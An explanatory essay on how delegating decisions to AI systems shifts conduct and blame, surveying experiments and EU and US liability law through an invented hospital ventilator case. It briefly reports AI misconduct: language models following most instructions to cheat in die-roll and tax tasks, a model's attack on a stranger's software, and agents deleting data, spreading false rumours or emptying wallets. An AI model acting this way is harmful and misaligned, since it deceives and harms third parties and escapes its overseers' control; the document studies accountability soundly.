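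The proposal doesn't entirely remove the older question. To decide whether a machine should apologise to the daughters, the hospital would have to know what an apology is for. If an apology is meant to express that someone understands and regrets what she did, then it matters whether the machine can understand or regret anything. But the hospital can settle the question of the signature without any theory of moral agency, by requiring a doctor's name and her own reasons on every order to withhold treatment.

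## How delegating to a machine changes conduct and blame

Researchers have studied how people behave when a program offers them a verdict and whom others blame afterwards, mostly by asking members of the public to play a small online game or react to an invented story. A hospital can't settle either question by requiring a doctor's name on every order, since the doctor may still behave differently when given a program's verdict, and the patient's family may still blame someone else.

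### Cheating through a machine

The die-roll task is a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number and earns that many cents. Nothing stops her from lying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave Americans ten rolls each. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported only sixes earned 60.

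In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Each participant who delegated could instruct the program in only one of three ways.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a program | 95% |
| A program, following a rule the participant wrote for each number on the die | About 75% |
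| A program, trained on one of three sets of example reports (honest, partly dishonest or always six) | About 50% |
| A program, set by a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

People who wrote rules could cheat only by stating the lie explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. People who chose dishonest examples or turned a dial towards profit could get a similar result without writing down the lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The explanation is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern that would confirm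 it.

The format also affects the percentages, because someone who clicked at random would choose honesty 33% of the time with the examples and 14% with the dial, where every position short of full accuracy counted as cheating. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Of these methods, choosing the examples is the most like building a moral adviser. A hospital manager who would never write "send expensive patients home early" could train the adviser on the files of a committee that usually approved early discharge. The experiment can't show how often managers would do this, because its participants had a few cents at stake, no colleagues watching and no identifiable victim.

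In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They reported requesting some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and earned money for following the instructions. A fourth study repeated the design with a tax task, in which people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

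Human agents followed only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on three of the four in the die-roll task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each instruction was the most effective measure.

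The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The human results are less likely to have dated. An organisation that replaces its staff with software loses the employees who would have refused a dishonest order, and needs another safeguard.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegating probably depends on what people stand to gain, since the die-roll task rewards private cheating and this game rewards cooperation.

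### How people rate machine moral judgement

People may rely more on a moral adviser if they think its judgement is good. Colin Allen and his co-authors proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than the person, so they also suggested asking the judge which answers are more moral.

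Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages, one by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4, explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. Participants who hadn't been told who wrote which rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. The ratings didn't clearly differ on compassion, emotion or bias.

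The researchers then told the participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair. 80% of them identified the computer's passage in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparison of quality but failed the original test.

Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had limited the length of GPT-4's passages and picked the best student answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

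A professional writer's advice is harder to beat than a first-year student's. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

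Meincke and colleagues used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. They recruited 187 people, including business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy. When participants had to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing who wrote which, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The expert panel chose it at a similar rate but was too small to establish a preference.

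A second experiment, with 642 people, measured resistance to machine advice. Before seeing any advice, 73% said they would rather get it from a human expert. In a group that saw both pieces of advice with the sources named, 53% judged the human's more useful, and in a group that saw them without the sources, 46% did. The drop from 73% to 53% is hard to interpret because the question also changed. The 53% and 46% are answers to the same question, so the gap between them is better evidence that some people mark advice down for coming from a machine.

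None of these ratings shows that GPT-4 is a moral agent, because people were rating a text. If a student copied out one of Appiah's columns, readers would rate it as highly as the original but learn nothing about the student's moral understanding. When Aharoni's participants judged the author of GPT-4's passages to be more virtuous, only seven of them had guessed that any of the authors was a machine. They also couldn't see how the author would behave, and a model's conduct can depart far from its answers, as Claude Mythos 5's did.

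### Whether autonomy shifts blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They then rated the blame on the AI and on its user from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
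|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Most of the blame shifted once the AI chose the method, and letting it choose the goal too made no further difference. None of these versions included a company, so participants couldn't blame one. When the researchers added the developer, participants judged it to be a major cause of the harm and gave the user, but not the AI, a smaller causal role. All the experiments used variations on one fictional crime, so the results may not be a good guide to mistakes in a hospital.

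*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a similar pattern with 300 people and a story about a legal decision. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The stories also gave the human less authority as the AI's involvement grew, so some of the drop in the human's rating is to be expected.

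There is much weaker evidence that describing a system as an agent protects the company behind it from blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital. One version described the program as acting and knowing things, and the other described it as a tool. Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent version reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, but the effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for the students' experience with AI. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72 out of 100) than in the tool version (69).

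*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about 100 people, some of whom were led to see more of a mind in an AI. Those participants held the AI more responsible and the company less so. The result for the company barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test for an effect in one direction, and would not have been significant in a test for an effect in either direction.

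In the two experiments, Dr. A.I. gives health advice and Carro and Lagnado's system steals money, but neither is described as having had moral training. The experiments therefore can't show whether a hospital that advertised its adviser as ethical would be blamed less, or blamed more for making a promise it couldn't keep.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame when they can no longer blame the machine. They asked 199 Americans to judge two of four stories as jurors, such as one in which an AI agent deletes a business's data. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

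Three participants gave identical first answers to a story about a leaked manuscript, assigning 15% of the fault to the AI, but their second answers differed.

| | Victim | Company deploying the AI | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| Second answer, participant P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second answer, participant P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Second answer, participant P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

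P167 moved the AI's whole share to the company. P099 kept the other three parties in the same proportions, which is what the following formula gives:

new share = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share)

For the victim, this is 100 × 10 / 85, or about 12%. P033 reduced the company's fault and more than doubled the victim's.

In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its fault went to the victim or user, which spared the company if the company ought to absorb all of that fault. If the remaining shares ought to stay in proportion instead, the company was spared in 27% of the 95 answers for which this can be calculated. The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to spare companies, because scaling up everyone's share requires no view about who deserves more blame. Even the 27% may include people who changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice without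 being told anything new.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the blame falls on an employee who had little control over the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

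*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a death in 2018, when an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver may well have been at fault for not watching the road, but the charge did not cover the company's decision to rely on one person to catch whatever the software missed.

The paper also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, so only the pilots could be found to have failed. Something similar could happen to the doctor who withheld the ventilator. If the specification requires the adviser only to match the committee on familiar cases, an investigator could conclude that the adviser worked and the doctor failed.

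Experiments offer some support for Elish's idea. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible for a shared mistake when the human's partner is an AI than when the partner is another human doing the same work. The paper attributes this to people doubting the AI's autonomy and so seeing the human as the one who was free to act. This is compatible with Carro and Lagnado's results, in which the user received most of the blame when the AI only followed orders.

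The employee may see it differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. There were six possible responses, but an AI system narrowed some participants' choice to four, two or one. Those left with a single option felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer more responsible. To them, part of the responsibility had disappeared, which is one way a responsibility gap can arise in practice. The doctor could always ignore the adviser, so she is closer to the participants who still had a choice.

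In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in their jobs. The six in healthcare made the final decisions themselves, while the five in management and related jobs worked with systems whose output people were expected to follow. Only the five in finance had to explain a system's decisions, which were to approve or refuse loans.

One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two similar customers, one approved and the other refused. He could tell the second only that he didn't know why. Two branch managers mentioned customers whose bankruptcies followed medical bills or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but it gave them few ways to add the missing information.

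These interviews show people answering for decisions they didn't make, which is not quite the same as taking the blame for them. Lee and colleagues didn't interview customers or employers, and five people are too few to show how common the problem is. The examples of each arrangement also came mainly from one line of work, so some of the differences between arrangements may reflect banking or medicine more than who makes the decision.

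A recruiting director among the 16 said that his team usually followed the system's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. The same could happen at the invented hospital, with no change to the software, if managers began asking doctors to justify each decision that departed from the software's answer. A doctor could then follow "permissible" without explanation, but would still be the one who had to face the daughters.

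## How the law assigns responsibility to deployers

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, owe a debt or be sued. Liability falls on people and organisations, even though members of the public assign some fault to AI systems, and whether or not the system meets anyone's standard of moral agency. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for AI, describes existing machines as agents or instruments of individuals and companies that are legal persons. It adds that fully autonomous machines may be quite different, and asks whether existing liability rules will be able to deal with them.

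The dead patient's daughters would therefore have to sue the doctor, the hospital or the software company. Their chances against each depend heavily on where they live.

### An airline's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the same website ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused.

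In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

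The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy in one respect, because the airline had a written policy and the chatbot misstated it. The hospital has no written policy on brain implants that contradict signed statements, so a court would have to decide what reasonable care means when nobody has written down a correct answer.

### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use AI systems. The invented hospital is a deployer under the Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a daughter who asks a chatbot at home about her mother's rights is not one.

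Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications or ranking emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

It is unclear whether the hospital's adviser is high-risk. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as treatment. The software company could argue that the adviser only predicts a committee's opinion. The daughters could answer that doctors use the prediction to decide whom to treat. If they are right, EU device rules would probably put the adviser in the highest risk class, because a wrong decision could kill someone. If the company is right, the adviser could be exempt from duties that apply to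 software for sorting CVs, even though it advises on withholding ventilators.

If the adviser is high-risk, the hospital has these duties among others:

| Deployer's duty | What it would mean for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Keep the adviser away from kinds of case that the company has excluded |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Make sure the night doctor can overrule the adviser and has someone to call |
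| Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it | Give doctors a form with room for what the implant produced |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may be dangerous | Stop using the adviser on cases like this one once the error comes to light |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Preserve the doctor's question and the adviser's verdict |

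The provider must also use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The 3,000 rulings might be good enough for an adviser that handles written refusals by silent patients, but they are much less adequate for one sold for any ethical question on a ward. The company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by narrowing the stated purpose, which moves responsibility for unusual cases to a hospital that ignores the limits.

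A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a general chatbot and turned it into a treatment adviser could become a provider. A hospital that retrained the adviser on its own new rulings could also become one, unless the original provider had planned for such retraining when it assessed the system.

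These duties are not yet in force. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act would do little for the daughters directly. Authorities can fine a hospital that neglects its duties, but the Act gives victims no claim for damages. It does give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but only if the system's purpose is on the Act's list. If the adviser is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the daughters would not have this right.

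### Compensation in Europe

The daughters would look first for compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Liability under it is strict, which means a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

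The directive's liability rules apply to manufacturers, makers of defective components, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms. They don't apply to a hospital that merely uses a defective program, unless the hospital substantially modifies the program outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. The provider under the AI Act will usually also be the manufacturer under the directive.

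A grieving family will find it hard to prove that a neural network was defective, so the directive helps them. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the training files. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

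The company might reply that the daughters are complaining about information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the physical paper. The new directive also excludes mere information. But the daughters can say that they are complaining about how the software works, because it issues a verdict even on cases for which its training gave it no basis. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the new rules.

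A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was meant to make claims against deployers easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a provider's or user's fault and the system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with the legislator Brando Benifei and reports renewed calls for European rules on AI liability.

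For now, a claim against the hospital depends on national law. In most countries the daughters would have to prove that the hospital or its doctor was at fault and that the fault caused the death. National rules on proof differ. German law, for example, presumes a treatment error when harm comes from a risk the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. Lawyers could argue over whether an unfamiliar case counts as such a risk, since the hospital controlled the adviser but not the patient's condition or her implant.

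### Negligence, products and employees in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so most disputes go through ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is difficult while people disagree about what counts as reasonable AI safety practice.

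A wrong verdict doesn't prove negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula in 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

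Suppose the hospital has about ten unfamiliar questions a year, and one in fifty leads to serious harm costing $1 million. The expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $200,000 a year. If the hospital could prevent most of that loss by paying $50,000 to keep a committee member on call, it should. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and juries judge more loosely, but the formula shows why a hospital can be negligent about a case it couldn't have described in advance.

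Product liability usually falls on the developer. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, and that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The decision did not establish that the chatbot was defective. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer and product law can handle much of AI liability.

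An employer can be liable for harm an employee causes, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. For example, a hospital has to pay if its clerk carelessly books an operation for a patient who has refused it. But the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. A program has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit a tort and the rule doesn't apply to it.

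If the scheduling agent makes the same mistake as the clerk, the patient may therefore have to prove that the hospital itself was careless. Unless courts extend the rule, a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software that makes the same errors.

Contracts raise a similar difficulty. If a hospital's agent orders ten thousand doses of the wrong drug, the supplier will want to be paid. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis of agents that act for consumers, predicts that the outcome of such disputes will depend on how much authority the user gave the agent and what other people could reasonably rely on. The supplier would have a stronger claim if the hospital had let the agent place large orders for months.

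Under a California law known as AB 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) interprets this as part of a wider trend towards holding accountable the people and companies behind an agent. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from a Stanford paper by Gervais and Nay that autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. Even with this defence barred, the daughters would still have to show that a particular defendant was careless or sold a defective product.

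Srinivasan (2026) thinks AB 316 works less well when several companies' agents combine without any person arranging it. A court would need records of every handoff to find out which agent went wrong, and rules for dividing the fault. One option is joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible party. If the daughters won $1 million from a company 60% at fault and a hospital 40% at fault, and the company was bankrupt, the hospital would have to pay the full amount. If each party paid only its own share, the daughters would get $400,000.

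### Bills before Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. Members of Congress have responded with several proposals. None had become law by early December 2026, and bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

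The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released as a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors seem to have in mind acts like Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software. Matthias thought that nobody could fairly take the blame for such acts, but Congress can decide who pays for them without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

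The draft also provides for government safety standards, and the sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft covers frontier models, the most capable ones, so it would not apply to a small classifier trained on 3,000 cases, but it might matter if the scheduling agent ran on a frontier model.

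Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which has a similar aim, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Two proposals from earlier in the year would impose a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Stone, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The other, a Senate draft from September, would impose the duty on AI firms but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

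The most detailed rules on deployers are in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley that covers AI systems of every size. A developer would be liable for harm if it

- failed to take reasonable care in designing the system,
- failed to give adequate instructions or warnings,
- made an express promise that the system didn't keep, or
- sold the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however careful it had been.

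The bill defines "design" to include the selection of training data and unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, so developers could not treat what a network learned from its labels as separate from the product they designed.

The bill treats deployers much more leniently than developers. A deployer is liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from a claim under the bill, provided that the developer is before the court and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or can't be brought before the court, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money from the developer later. The bill also prohibits developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, such as a software company's licence agreement with the hospital.

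The RISE Act, another U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would instead give developers immunity from certain claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product. According to VentureBeat's *RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer would earn this immunity by publishing information about its training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and known failures, and keeping it up to date. It would lose the immunity if it were reckless or missed the deadline for updates. Doctors would remain liable to their patients.

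Advocates outside Congress have drafted bills too. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own" and make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A companion bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends that Congress treat AI systems as products, adopt joint and several liability, and set some limits on powerful developers' ability to pass their liability on to others by contract.

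### Making the system itself answerable

Some lawyers would give AI systems legal personality. Companies already have it, though people don't generally think companies have feelings. On this view, personality is a practical way to decide who can own property, make contracts and pay damages, so a system wouldn't have to be a moral agent to qualify. Others think personality should recognise a being's moral worth, in which case questions about consciousness and understanding would matter in court.

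In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest, a former federal judge, calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept that has changed throughout American history. She expects courts to face hard ethical questions about whether to extend it to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it called for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

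*Tool or Colleague?* argues against personhood for AI, and notes that people have already made the same kind of argument for companies, fetuses, animals and trees. Another objection is practical. If the hospital's adviser were a legal person with $1,000 in its account, the daughters could win their case against it and collect only $1,000. The company could also argue that they should no longer sue the company over a defective product, because the adviser was now a person responsible for its own mistakes.

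Legislators could protect the daughters just as well by requiring the company or the hospital to buy insurance as by making every such system a legal person with enough money or insurance of its own. Legal personality would add something only if there were no person or organisation to hold liable for the system.

The Institute for Law & AI discusses a more modest change, giving AI agents legal duties. If the scheduling agent breached a duty, a court could then make the hospital pay, as it would for a clerk's breach. This would extend employers' liability to AI agents without giving them any money or rights. However, courts would have to work out what a reasonable AI agent does. The tribunal in *Moffatt* avoided that question by asking whether the airline itself had taken reasonable care.

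In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, suggests learning from how the law treats dogs and their wild relatives. He sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible owner.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
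| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

If a dog bites someone, the victim can sue its owner, but nobody is responsible for what a wolf does. Weinstock expects some AI agents to be like wolves, with no owner to hold responsible, because thousands of layers of agents could give each other tasks until no one can trace an action back to a person. Others might keep running after everyone has forgotten them. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner. He is also open to giving ownerless agents a form of legal personality, which he prefers to call incorporation.

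The comparison is useful for agents on the internet, but it understates how far the law already covers wolves. Under traditional common law, a person who keeps a wolf is strictly liable when it injures someone. Somebody starts every AI agent, directly or through another agent, so the difficulty is mostly in finding that person and proving the connection. Collars address that difficulty directly, unlike incorporation. The hospital's adviser has an obvious owner and can contribute to a death, so it is a pit bull in Weinstock's scheme. The hospital's case depends on whether an owner should be liable for all the harm such a system causes or only for harm caused by careless handling, which the scheme doesn't settle.

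### The ventilator case under EU rules

Suppose the hospital is in Germany and bought the adviser in 2027, and the patient died later that year. The new Product Liability Directive applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not start until August 2028.

A German court would first have to decide whether the doctor should have followed the signed statement. Patients in Germany can revoke such a statement at any time without formality, so a spoken "yes" to the ventilator would normally be enough to revoke it. Nobody has settled whether words from a device that gets one answer in five wrong count as the patient's own. The court could find fault with the doctor without treating the implant as reliable, because an unclear answer is a reason to ask again.

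The daughters would ask for the training files to support a claim against the software company. The files would contain many written refusals but no case in which a device contradicted one. That gap alone doesn't make the program defective, since no collection covers everything. It becomes strong evidence of a defect if the company sold the adviser for every kind of case and gave it no way to decline a question.

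The company could try to defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is weak if the defect is that the adviser answers unfamiliar questions with the same confidence as familiar ones, because researchers had known about that problem for years, even if no one had thought of brain implants.

Causation is a more serious obstacle. The doctor had a signed statement in front of her, so she might have withheld the ventilator anyway. Her testimony about why she consulted the adviser could matter more than anything in the training files.

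The daughters would have to sue the hospital under German law on treatment and fault, because it isn't a manufacturer. Their best argument would be that the hospital put the adviser on every ward without telling doctors which cases it was unsuited to. They could also point to the hospital's duty to provide competent oversight if the death had happened after August 2028 and the adviser was a high-risk device to which that duty applied. A breach would help to show fault, but they would still have to connect it to the death.

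### The ventilator case under US rules

In an American state, the daughters would probably begin with a malpractice claim. Many states let a patient revoke a written refusal in any way that communicates her intention, and many protect doctors who follow one in good faith. The dispute would be over whether a reasonably careful doctor would have taken the implant's answer as a possible revocation and repeated the question. The adviser's verdict wouldn't excuse the doctor, though a jury might be more sympathetic if the hospital had told her to rely on it.

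If the doctor was negligent and the hospital employed her, the hospital would have to pay for her mistake. It could also be liable for its own mistakes, such as leaving her without anyone to call. The hospital's general lack of preparation for novel cases counts against it more than the novelty of this case does.

A product claim against the company would usually require a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. The most obvious one is a third label that sends unfamiliar cases to the committee. The company would say it had no choice because the committee had used only two labels. The daughters could reply that the company chose the data, and that a program can flag a case unlike any in its files even if none of those files has a third label.

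Under the AI LEAD Act, the main dispute would become whether the risk was foreseeable when the company sold the adviser, which the daughters would have to prove. They would do best to describe it as the risk of unfamiliar cases rather than the risk of a faulty brain implant. The company might argue that the adviser's limits were obvious to any doctor and needed no warning, but a doctor cannot tell from the word "permissible" on a screen what the training files contain.

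The hospital could ask the court to dismiss it from that claim, as long as it had used the adviser as the company intended and the company could pay. If the company had restricted the adviser to written refusals by silent patients, and the hospital's managers had knowingly used it for everything else, the hospital could be liable as if it had built the adviser itself.

Under the RISE Act, the same facts could count against the doctor and the hospital. Suppose the company had published a notice that in none of its 3,000 cases did a device's output contradict a signed refusal. Together with the other required disclosures, that notice could help protect the company from the daughters' claim. If the hospital's managers had read the notice and never passed it on to the night staff, it would also be the daughters' best evidence against the hospital.
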